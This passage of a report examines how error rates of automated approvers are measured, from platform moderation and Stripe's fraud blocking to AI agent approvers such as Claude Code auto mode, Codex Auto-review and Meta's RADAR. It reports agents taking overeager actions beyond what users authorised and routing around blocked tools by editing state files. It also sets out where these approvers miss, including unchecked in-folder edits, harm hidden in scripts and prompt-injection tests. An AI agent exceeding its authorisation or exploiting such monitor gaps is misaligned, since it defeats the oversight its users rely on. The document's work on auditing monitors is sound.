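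In a year of production, samples weighted by the score contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations of three policies as samples weighted by views alone. These gains are hard to interpret because Pinterest keeps the prevalence of violations confidential. For one policy, 10,000 labels a day are enough to detect a 5% change in the weekly rate. The paper's planning formula then gives a daily 95% interval of about 7% of the rate on either side. In the running example, a uniform audit of 10,000 approvals would have a margin of 43% of the rate. The difference could arise because weighting is as effective as collecting about 40 times as many labels, or because violations of this policy are far more common than the approver's errors. The simulated gain of 3.4 times suggests that the second explanation accounts for most of it.

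### A language model as the auditor

Pinterest used to measure prevalence monthly or quarterly because human review was slow and expensive. Using a language model cut the cost per label by about 95%.

Before Pinterest launches a metric, the model and its prompt have to reach a minimum quality on a gold set, which is a set of posts labelled by policy experts. Pinterest also compares the model's prevalence estimate with one based on the majority vote of three human reviewers on each post. It launches the metric only if the differences are within a tolerance set for that policy. The paper doesn't give the tolerances. After launch, people check a random subsample of each day's posts, drawn with known probabilities, and Pinterest periodically tests the model on a refreshed gold set.

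The published comparison covers two policies and uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A majority vote of three language models scored 1.8 percentage points below a single human reviewer on one policy and 0.6 points below on the other, while a majority vote of three people scored 3.4 and 2.7 points above. Individual models varied much more, with recall ranging from 14 points below the single reviewer to 8 points above, so swapping one model for another could greatly change an organisation's measured error rate.

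Pinterest normally reports the measured prevalence of violations without correcting it for the model's mistakes. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the model's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of that prevalence. Just below that threshold, about one in ten reported violations could be false. A constant bias of that size has little effect on trends, but it matters to anyone who wants to know the actual prevalence, and the 95% interval doesn't account for it.

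When an alert reports an unusual change, staff run the model again on the same posts and send experts the violations that most affect the estimate. This review can only lower the estimate, because the experts see only posts the model labeled as violations. The random human checks are the better safeguard because they also include posts the model passed.

Pinterest also reuses the labels to compare versions of its product. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company measures the share of each risk-score band that belongs to a category, then applies those shares to the mix of scores in about 250 experimental groups a day. In about 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained a direct estimate from language-model labels 92% of the time. That is a good result, given that the direct estimates have sampling error too, but the comparison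 can't detect mistakes in the labels that both methods share.

One experiment filtered out posts with high scores. The score-based method estimated reductions of 27% and 36% in two categories, while direct labelling estimated 19% and 24%. Chance could explain the gap. Still, a company that uses the same score to filter posts and to measure the result should expect to overestimate the filter's effect whenever the score is wrong.

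### YouTube's violative view rate and Meta's prevalence

YouTube's violative view rate is also a share of views. It was 0.18% in early 2021, close to the running example's false-approval rate of 0.21%. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, explains that YouTube divides views into five strata by risk score and has people judge thousands of sampled views a day. Each day, YouTube reallocates the labels among the strata based on violation rates from the previous 90 days. The table shows Barnett's hypothetical day, which resembles YouTube's real traffic.

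| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score yet | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |
| All views | 100% | 0.2% | 4,000 |

The standard error is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a uniform sample, so stratifying takes about 42% fewer labels for the same precision. Splitting each scored stratum in two would lower the standard error by only another 4%. Averaged over the 91 days of a quarter, the margin of error is about 0.011 points, close to the 0.01 that YouTube published. That precision takes about 364,000 human labels a quarter, far more than most owners of an approver could afford.

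Liu describes two ways such a system can go wrong. If the auditor sets next month's sampling rates from past results, a score band where the audit found no violations may get a rate of zero. Liu's remedy is to draw 10% to 50% of the sample without regard to risk. The other problem is late verdicts. If reviewers handle high-scoring videos first, the unreviewed ones are mostly low-risk, and an average over the finished reviews is too high. Calculating the violation rate separately in each score band corrects for this, unless violations take longer to judge than other videos with the same score.

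Meta also samples views, at higher rates where violations are more likely, and publishes a 95% range for each policy on Facebook and Instagram. When violations are too rare to estimate, it publishes only an upper limit. Meta released its code for score-weighted sampling as ml_sampler. Dobi and colleagues list the public repository as archived in 2021.

Meta's recent figures show how much labelling can change the result. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because the company had changed its reviewers' training and workflow. Meta also said there that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. In the next one, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models it deployed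 for enforcement. This may be right, but the change in measurement could also explain some of the fall.

Rule changes also affect the measured rate. YouTube notes that a stricter gambling policy slightly raised its violative view rate in 2025, although the videos themselves had not become worse.

Some other published figures resemble recall but count only the violations that somebody caught. Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US* (2026) reports that automated systems first detected 11 million of the 11.15 million videos that YouTube removed between April and June 2026, or 99%. Estimating recall also requires a sample of what stayed up. Wei (2023) showed in simulations that stratified sampling with trained classifiers can do this efficiently, and applied the method to part of Reddit.

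### What outsiders have checked

Outside checks of these figures are limited. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated. Its opinion, in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), covers the calculations and the controls around them. It does not cover whether Meta identified and labelled violations correctly, and the error in the Instagram figure arose in labelling.

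Google commissioned and paid for Barnett's review of YouTube. Barnett endorsed the statistical method after reading internal documents and interviewing staff, but had no access to the data or code and didn't assess the reviewers' accuracy. The review's conclusion gives the violative view rate as about 0.01%, but that is the margin of error, and the review's table lists the rate as 0.18%.

Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* gives an independent estimate of how much misinformation users see. Professional fact-checkers labelled random samples of posts from six platforms, weighted by exposure. The estimate doesn't test the platforms' own figures, because a post can be false without breaking a platform's rules.

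The companies also choose what to disclose. According to CNET's *YouTube shares how many times rule-breaking videos get viewed*, YouTube has never published its total number of views, so readers can't use the rate to calculate how many times rule-breaking videos were viewed. Pinterest publishes relative gains but not absolute levels. A company whose system had failed would have little reason to write about it. The disclosures are therefore good evidence that weighted audits can run every day for years on changing traffic, but much weaker evidence that any particular error rate is right.

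### Releasing blocked payments to find false refusals

Prevalence does not measure false refusals. Meta measures those separately by having people review a sample of the posts it removed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the method. In the latest figures, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, so roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was a mistake.

Meta can do this because a removed post still exists. Stripe faces the selective-labels problem described earlier, because it learns of fraud from cardholders' disputes and nobody disputes a blocked payment. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained that Stripe therefore let through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked and waited to see what happened.

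In Manapat's hypothetical example, the fraud model would block 100,000 payments with scores above 50. Stripe releases 5% of them at random, and 1,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be legitimate. Each released payment represents 20, so the model would have wrongly blocked about 20,000. An audit of only the approved payments, however large, could not have found these errors. The other 4,000 released payments are fraudulent and represent 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through, so the model's recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

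Measuring this way lets those 4,000 frauds through. To reduce that number, Stripe released payments less often as the score rose, since a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent and releasing it adds little information. The table applies this method to the same 100,000 payments, with invented shares of good payments in each score band.

| Score | Would be blocked | Chance of release | Good payments released | Frauds released | Weight | Estimated false refusals |
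|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–60 | 20,000 | 10% | 1,200 | 800 | 10 | 12,000 |
| 61–80 | 30,000 | 4% | 240 | 960 | 25 | 6,000 |
| 81–100 | 50,000 | 2% | 40 | 960 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 1,480 | 2,720 | | 20,000 |

This design lets through 2,720 frauds instead of 4,000, and the standard error of the estimate is about 600 payments under either design. If the average fraud costs $100, the measurement costs $272,000 instead of $400,000. Manapat imagines a risk team with a measurement budget of $10,000 a month. That would cover 100 frauds and give a 95% interval of roughly 14,000 to 26,000 for the number of false refusals.

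The chance of release shouldn't fall too steeply. Suppose Stripe released only one in 10,000 payments in the top band. In about four months out of five, it would release no good payment from that band and estimate 18,000 false refusals. In the other months, a single good payment would add 10,000 to the estimate. Manapat showed that Stripe's real figures jumped in this way whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the 90-day window.

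Stripe can also use the log of released payments to test other rules. The table shows that raising the threshold from 50 to 60 would stop Stripe from blocking 12,000 good payments but let through 8,000 more frauds. Without random releases, Stripe would have no outcomes for payments above the old threshold, and it would train its next model on data from which the current one had removed most of the fraud. Manapat described a retrained model that looked much worse than its predecessor mainly for this reason, rather than because criminals had adapted.

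The method has two practical difficulties. Disputes can take weeks or months to arrive, so the estimate is always somewhat out of date. A criminal may also try the same card ten times in a row, so the attempts aren't independent. Manapat recommends releasing or blocking each payment session as a whole.

The talk uses made-up numbers to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often Stripe's system was wrong. Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout* reports that the system blocked $110 billion of fraud in 2025, but that total doesn't show how many good payments the system also blocked.

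Releasing a random share of refused transactions suits payments because each payment has a known maximum loss. An approver of an AI agent's commands can't safely release one in 50 of the commands most likely to wipe a disk. Its owner could release refused commands only where a mistake is easy to undo, run others in a disposable copy of the system, and have people judge the rest.

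## What the makers of automated approvers have measured

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all published figures on how well their approvers work, but none of these figures is a false-approval rate or a miss rate for live traffic. Most come from cases that somebody wrote or had already noticed. The rest describe decisions on real work but don't include a human check of whether randomly chosen approvals were right.

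### Which requests each approver judges

The figures are hard to compare partly because each approver checks a different set of actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review those edits later. A classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might skew its decisions, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain planted instructions.

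The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast and errs toward blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first blocked. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three such blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

OpenAI's Codex runs most of its agent's actions in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no network access by default. Auto-review, a second Codex agent, judges only requests to act outside the sandbox, according to the product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely damage. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four refusals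 the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

Meta's RADAR judges finished code changes instead of commands, and sends any change it doesn't approve to a human reviewer.

A harmful edit inside the project folder therefore counts as a false approval by auto mode as a whole, but not as a mistake by its classifier. Auditors have to decide whether they are measuring the classifier's errors or those of auto mode as a whole.

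### The published figures side by side

The table lists the main figures, all from 2026, in order of publication. An action is overeager when the agent does more than the user authorised.

| Approver | Result | Cases | How they were chosen | Who decided the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March | 0.4% of good requests refused | 10,000 tool calls | Real work by Anthropic employees | Not stated |
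| Auto mode, March | 17% miss rate | 52 overeager actions | An employee refused the action, or someone flagged it later | People who noticed the action |
| Auto mode, March | 5.7% miss rate | 1,000 attempts to send data out | Synthetic | Dangerous by design |
| Auto-review, April | 99.1% approved | Requests to leave the sandbox, number not given | Real work at OpenAI that users had approved | The users |
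| Auto-review, April | 90.3% recall, or a 9.7% miss rate | Overeager actions, number not given | Synthetic | Dangerous by design |
| RADAR, May | A third of the reversals and a fiftieth of the incidents of other changes | 535,290 code changes | Rules that select low-risk changes | Engineers who later noticed a fault |
| Auto mode, August | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of sessions, against 6.3% with manual approval | Sessions, number not given | A safety pipeline had flagged them | An AI model |
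| Auto mode, August | Miss rate down from 12% to 7% | Attacks inserted into real coding sessions, number not given | An outside red team designed them | Dangerous by design |

### Nine misses among 52 noticed actions

Sampling error is a minor problem for the measured rate of auto mode's false refusals. If the classifier blocked 40 of 10,000 harmless calls, the exact 95% interval is 0.29% to 0.54%. However, Anthropic doesn't say who decided that the blocked calls were harmless. If it counted every block as a mistake, the true rate is somewhat lower.

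The miss rate is much less certain. Seventeen percent of 52 is about 9 actions, and the exact 95% interval for 9 out of 52 runs from 8% to 30%. (The count may not be exactly 9. Anthropic gives the first stage's miss rate as 6.6%, which isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may have averaged several runs.)

The way the cases were chosen is a bigger problem, and the interval doesn't account for it. An action could enter the test only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it afterwards. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are probably subtler, and the classifier may miss more of them. Anthropic also used these test cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that its test set for an AI code reviewer had a similar limit, since it contained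 only issues people had already found.

To calculate a false-approval rate from Anthropic's two rates, we also need to know what share of requests are dangerous. In the running example, 1,000 of 101,000 requests should be refused. At auto mode's published rates, the approver would let through 170 of those 1,000 and refuse 400 good requests, for a false-approval rate of 0.17%. If only 100 requests were dangerous, the rate would be 0.017%. The first stage alone would let through only 66 of the 1,000 dangerous requests but refuse 8,500 good ones. The second stage makes the product usable by reducing those refusals to 400, but it adds about 100 false approvals.

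In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. To judge such a case, a human auditor needs to see what the user asked for as well as the command.

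### Why a high approval rate shows little about safety

OpenAI's 99.1% is the share of user-approved requests that Auto-review also approved. It measures how little friction Auto-review adds, and Trębacz and colleagues list it under usability. An approver that approved everything would score 100%. If a user had carelessly approved a dangerous request, Auto-review would raise its score by approving it too. That is a real possibility, since most of the testers in Anthropic's study of 1,053 people approved a clearly dangerous command.

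They also report an effective approval rate of 99.93% for all actions. This rate is even less informative about safety, because it counts the 9,280 sandboxed actions in every 10,000 as approved even though Auto-review never reviewed them.

To measure safety, the makers rely on recall in synthetic tests. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Without the number of cases, readers can't calculate a confidence interval for that rate.

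The choice of cases can change such a result substantially. In tests of prompt injection, where planted text tries to hijack the agent, recall was 99.3% for three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues included other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. They explain that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the test's labels were wrong, and the miss rate is between 0.7% and 9.8%, depending on who decides the disputed cases.

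A third test, on a benchmark called MonitoringBench, gave a recall of 96.1%. A sequence of actions counted as caught if Auto-review would have refused any action in it, even a harmless one. Long sequences are easy to catch under this rule, since an approver that refused 1% of actions at random would catch about 40% of sequences with 50 actions.

Synthetic tests also contain only failures that somebody thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

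### Flagged sessions and designed attacks

For its August comparison, Anthropic used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

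Those percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't give the real flagging rates. The calculation also leaves out harm the pipeline missed, which may differ between the two modes. Anthropic could estimate that harm by having people check a random sample of unflagged sessions and weighting the results to represent all of them. Users could also choose between the modes, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

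The red-team result comes from a two-week pilot by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original miss rate on these unseen attacks was also 12%, the new rate would be about 7.8%. Anthropic's figure of 7% includes the attacks Apollo had shared, on which the classifier had an advantage.

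This is good evidence that the changes also helped against attacks Anthropic had not seen. The average is not a miss rate for live traffic, as Anthropic says itself, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. A different mix of attacks would have given a different average. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates, but it raises the question of whether an approver should block a risky change when the agent writes it or only when the agent runs or publishes it. Any auditor would face this question, and one who expects the earlier block will count more false approvals.

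Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. Repeated attempts at one scenario aren't independent, so it is safer to treat the result as 0 failures in 72 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 4.1%. Auto mode also had very few attacks to block, because the models themselves ignored the planted instructions. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without auto mode.

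The same test was more informative about Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review, so about three in ten of the attacks that would have worked still succeeded. Part of the reduction may come from the sandbox. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, and Anthropic notes that this could change the result.

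### How 17% and 81% can both be right

The highest published miss rate for auto mode comes from an outside study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces AmPermBench, a test built from 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves open exactly what the agent may touch or how much damage it could do. The tasks involve deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up stored files. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Claude Opus labelled the agent's actions and people verified the labels.

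The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the table shows how auto mode treated them. The split between the first two rows is calculated from the published rates.

| | Should have been blocked | Of these, blocked | Should have been allowed | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier judged the action | 91 | 27 | 69 | 22 |
| Auto mode allowed the action without a check | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
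| All actions | 142 | 27 | 111 | 22 |

Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 87%. Of these misses, 51 were file edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. Agents often made such edits when the usual command-line tool was unavailable, for instance by changing the file that recorded a system's state. This happened most in the clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 93% of the unauthorised actions. How many actions auto mode misses this way depends on how often the usual tool is unavailable, and the test environment may have made that unusually common.

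Anthropic's 17% is a miss rate for the classifier, so the closer comparison is with the classifier's 64 misses among the 91 actions it judged, or 70%. The remaining difference probably comes mostly from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions had all struck somebody as wrong, whereas AmPermBench places authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so an action can look routine and still affect the wrong target. Machine Heart reports that auto mode missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object, and 78% when it covered the largest group of objects. The classifier seems better at detecting bulk operations than small, precise mistakes.

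Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and 17% to the different workloads. The miss rate on live traffic is an average over all kinds of dangerous action, weighted by how common each kind is. If a tenth of dangerous actions resembled those in AmPermBench and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, auto mode would miss about 23% of them. If half did, it would miss 49%. Neither test shows the real mixture, but a random sample of live requests would. Both tests were run before Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

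### Two later tests by outsiders

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on actions that a task did not require. For 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work, they generated calls that an agent could make but did not need, such as changing the wrong standing order at a bank. They then had the agent propose each call and recorded whether auto mode allowed it. Each call counted for 1 to 27 points, depending on whether its effects could be undone and whether they reached other people or money.

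Auto mode's harm-weighted miss rate, the share of the weighted total that it allowed, was 30%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 34%. Its unweighted miss rate was 54%, so it was better at stopping the more dangerous calls. It refused only 4 to 8 of the 316 calls that the tasks were authorized to make, or 1.3% to 2.5%. Four research systems had harm-weighted miss rates of only 8% to 13% in the main comparison, but they refused 5% to 40% of the same 316 calls.

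Approving a call the task doesn't require counts against auto mode here, but it isn't always a false approval. Few users would object to an unneeded check of an account balance, for example. Auto mode also doesn't always give the same verdict on the same call, which is more useful for an auditor to know. In three identical runs, its overall score barely changed, but any two runs disagreed on 4% to 5% of calls. An auditor therefore has to use the logged verdict, because asking the approver again may produce a different one.

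Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how often a task ended in harm. In 682 coding tasks where the obvious way to fulfil a request causes damage, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approver. The rate depends heavily on the agent, and a different agent with no approver caused harm in 52.7% of the same tasks. Wu and colleagues also replaced the model behind auto mode's classifier with one from OpenAI, and used different software for the runs without an approver. The 14.8% is therefore not an error rate for the product Anthropic sells, and the gap of five percentage points doesn't cleanly measure what auto mode prevents.

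They could not fairly include Auto-review, because most of the harms in these tasks would happen inside its default sandbox and never reach it.

A second set of tasks hid the harm inside a script, build file or program that the user had asked the agent to run. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Under auto mode, 63% of the harmful tasks caused damage. Wu and colleagues then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own approver, which first runs each command in an isolated environment and checks what changed. The share fell to 7%, and the new approver blocked only 2% of the harmless twins. A human auditor who reads only the command can miss the same harm as a classifier that reads only the command. Auditors should therefore also read the code that the command ran, or repeat the command in a disposable copy of the system.

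### How RADAR selects low-risk changes

RADAR's low rates of reversals and incidents reflect both its decisions and the rules about which changes it may approve. Adams and colleagues describe different rules for four kinds of change:

- Fixed transformations, such as a mechanical renaming, need approval only once. After that, RADAR accepts every change the transformation produces without an AI review.
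- If an AI model generates the changes in a bulk edit, each one has to pass a set of fixed rules, a risk score and a review by a language model.
- Changes from Meta's coding agent have to pass the same checks. The agent works from reusable instructions called runbooks, and a runbook qualifies only if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and engineers have rarely reversed or rejected its changes. Daily limits also apply.
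- Changes written by people qualify only if the author meets requirements such as experience and the change is, by default, among the 5% with the lowest risk scores. RADAR excludes open-source code and code covered by American financial-reporting law.

The language-model reviewer must have a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and place every part of the change in a safe category. Meta's departments can set their own risk thresholds, and one effectively ignores the risk score for changes written by software.

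Selection could account for much of the difference in incidents. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the 10% of changes with the highest risk scores include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would have an incident rate about one-thirteenth that of the riskiest 10%, even if nobody reviewed them. RADAR usually applies much stricter thresholds. The rule for runbooks adds to the effect. A runbook that causes an incident loses its eligibility, so eligible runbooks always have clean recent records.

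The published reversal rate also includes changes that RADAR reviewed but did not land. If all the reversed changes were ones it landed, the reversal rate for landed changes would be about half the rate for other changes, instead of a third of it.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold for some changes from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety, but their published ratios cover all 535,290 changes together, so readers can't compare the changes approved under the old threshold with those approved under the new one.

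RADAR has a form of human audit after approval. A change written by a person can go live immediately if it passes a first set of checks, with a human review afterwards. That review can be waived if the change also passes a stricter second set. Changes written by software go live after a delay, during which a person can reject them.

Adams and colleagues don't report how many faults these later reviews found. Even that number would not give RADAR's error rate, because changes whose review is waived have no chance of being selected. Meta could fix this by sending a small random share of the waived changes to reviewers and recording the probability of selection.

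### What a live audit would have to add

As of early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta do not appear to have published a human audit, weighted or unweighted, of a random sample of live approvals with a confidence bound. Meta publishes no figure for RADAR comparable to its prevalence estimates for Facebook and Instagram. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, and said that its published data covered only Claude Code.

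According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure miss rates on open-ended real traffic. OpenAI was describing a separate system that monitors its agents after they act, but the same difficulty applies to Auto-review.

To turn the existing figures into an error rate, a maker would have to publish:

- the number of approvals in a stated period, for each version of the approver and each class of request, including actions that skip the check;
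- the probability with which it sampled each class, and the number of false approvals that human auditors found there;
- the auditors' own error rates, from expert rechecks;
- a separate sample of refusals, to estimate the miss rate;
- an upper confidence bound for each class and for the total.

In OpenAI's illustrative breakdown, Auto-review approves 713 requests for every 7 it refuses. If auditors checked 3,000 random approvals and found no errors, the upper bound on the false-approval rate would be 0.1%, or about 0.7 false approvals for every 7 refusals. The miss rate would then be at most about 9% if all the refusals were right, but could be as high as 17% if only half of them were.

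However, auditors would be lucky to find no errors. If Auto-review missed 9.7% of dangerous requests on live traffic, as it did in the synthetic test, they would expect to find about three false approvals among the 3,000. The bound on the miss rate would then be 21%, even if every refusal was right. Actions inside the sandbox would need a separate sample.

Organisations that use Codex could collect some of these data themselves. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex keeps transcripts of Auto-review sessions on the user's computer by default, so a company could draw a random sample of its own approvals and have people judge them.

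## Should measured accuracy limit what an approver may do, and be published?

An organisation that has audited its approver must then decide how to use the result. It can set up a gate, which lets the approver decide a class of requests only while its measured error stays within a stated limit. It can also publish the result so that outsiders can judge the approver. American food assistance and European platform regulation have used versions of these ideas, and both show that the details matter a lot.

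### The case for a limit set in advance

Without a gate, an approver's owner is under pressure to let it approve more, because users complain about false refusals while most false approvals go unnoticed. The maker also gains from approvals, because an agent that rarely stops is more useful and easier to sell. A month without a visible disaster looks like a reason to widen the approver's powers, even if the approver made 210 false approvals that month, as in the running example.

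A company that decides what error rate is acceptable only after measuring a rate of 0.6% can easily persuade itself that 0.6% is fine. A limit set before the audit is harder to adjust to fit the result. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, makes a similar point about platforms, which can't miss a target if they publish their error rates without ever setting one.

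Some companies already use partial gates. Meta's RADAR stops accepting changes from a runbook that has caused an incident, and Pinterest launches a metric only if its language model's estimate is close enough to a human estimate. Neither rule, as published, tests an upper confidence bound on the error rate.

### Why the gate should test the upper bound

Suppose the error limit for a class of requests is 0.5%. If the gate tested the estimated error rate, an approver that was wrong 1% of the time could pass by luck, since 37% of audits of 100 cases would find no errors. A maker with a bad approver would do best to audit as few cases as possible. Testing the 95% upper bound reverses that incentive. An audit of 100 cases that finds no errors gives a bound of about 3%, so the gate stays closed until the maker gathers more evidence.

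If the auditor samples uniformly within the class, the exact bound falls below 0.5% after 598 audits with no errors, or after 947 with one. An approver whose true error rate is exactly 0.5% then has a 5% chance of passing.

However, good approvers often fail too. One with a true error rate of 0.25%, half the limit, completes 598 audits without an error only 22% of the time. A larger sample helps because an approver can make a few errors and still pass.

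| Audits | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | If it is 0.25% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 947 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 76% |
| 2,100 | 5 | 5% | 57% | 98% |
| 3,900 | 12 | 5% | 81% | over 99% |
| 5,100 | 17 | 5% | 90% | over 99% |

As with any exact bound, the auditor has to choose a row in advance.

These figures also assume that auditors catch every false approval. If they catch 70%, the first test needs 855 clean audits instead of 598.

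A warning zone limits the harm from an unlucky audit. An approver in the zone keeps its existing powers but gets no new ones while the auditor enlarges the sample. To keep the total risk of a wrong pass at 5%, each of two looks at the results is allowed 2.5%. The approver passes at the first look if 736 audits find no errors, or at the second if about 4,700 audits, including the first 736, find no more than 14. It fails as soon as the auditor finds a fifteenth error. An approver with a true error rate of 0.25% passes at the first look 16% of the time, and by the second about 80% of the time. One with a rate of 0.05% passes at the first look 69% of the time, so most approvers that accurate never need the larger sample. An approver with a rate of 2% would typically reach its fifteenth error after about 750 audits.

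### Rules for a workable gate

Each class of request needs its own limit. With 3,900 uniform audits and a single 0.5% limit on all approvals, the approver in the running example would pass 93% of the time, even though 2% of its high-stakes approvals are false.

The limits should also reflect harm, which can make some of them impossible to test. If the company accepts a 0.5% error rate for routine requests and wants the same expected harm per approval in every class, the limit is 0.05% for novel requests and 0.005% for high-stakes ones. Showing that a rate is below 0.005% takes about 60,000 audits that find no errors, and this approver takes 30 months to make that many high-stakes approvals, so no realistic audit could show that it meets the limit. The company would have to leave those requests to people, make the actions reversible, or openly accept a higher limit.

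A pass should expire, perhaps after three months, because the bound describes only the period that the auditors sampled. It should also end when the developer changes the approver's model, the agent it checks or the approval policy. A new version can build a fresh record in shadow mode, where it judges real requests while the old version or a person makes the decisions. Auditors then label a random sample of the requests that the new version would have approved. Developers may have tuned the new version on labels from earlier audits, so those labels can quickly rule out a poor version but can't replace fresh ones.

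Repeated tests need a shared limit on the total risk of a wrong pass. An approver with a true error rate of exactly 0.5% that takes a new test every month, each with a 5% risk of a wrong pass, has a 46% chance of passing at least once in a year. A confidence sequence solves this problem for a single unchanged version. A maker could still get new attempts by releasing trivial updates, so the gate should also limit the total risk across versions. It could allow a 2.5% risk at the first attempt, 1.25% at the second and half as much each time after that, so the total never exceeds 5%. The number of clean audits required would rise from 736 at the first attempt to 875 at the second and 1,013 at the third. A maker that has fixed a fault may ask to restart the count, but somebody else should decide.

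The organisation should also write down beforehand what happens when a class fails. The class goes back to a slower route, such as human review, and auditors search the approvals made since it last passed for similar mistakes. One catastrophic false approval should suspend the class immediately, whatever the measured rate.

Incident reports can justify restricting what an approver may do but never expanding it, because they show only a minimum error rate. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform that has promised an error rate of at most 3% removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. If those reversals were correct, the error rate is at least 4.7%, however unrepresentative the people who appealed. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes. Similarly, 501 confirmed false approvals among 100,000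 would prove a breach of a 0.5% limit without any audit, but a log with only a few incidents can't show whether the limit was met.

### Who draws the sample and employs the auditors

When an approver's measured accuracy limits what it may do, its owner has a reason to find fewer errors. SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, shows how people can do that without tampering with the random sample. The federal government funds the benefits, and states decide who receives them and how much. According to APHSA (2026), an association of state agencies, each state reviews about 1,000 randomly chosen cases a year. Federal reviewers then recheck some of them. The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid. For many years, the federal government paid bonuses to states with low or improving rates and could fine those with high ones.

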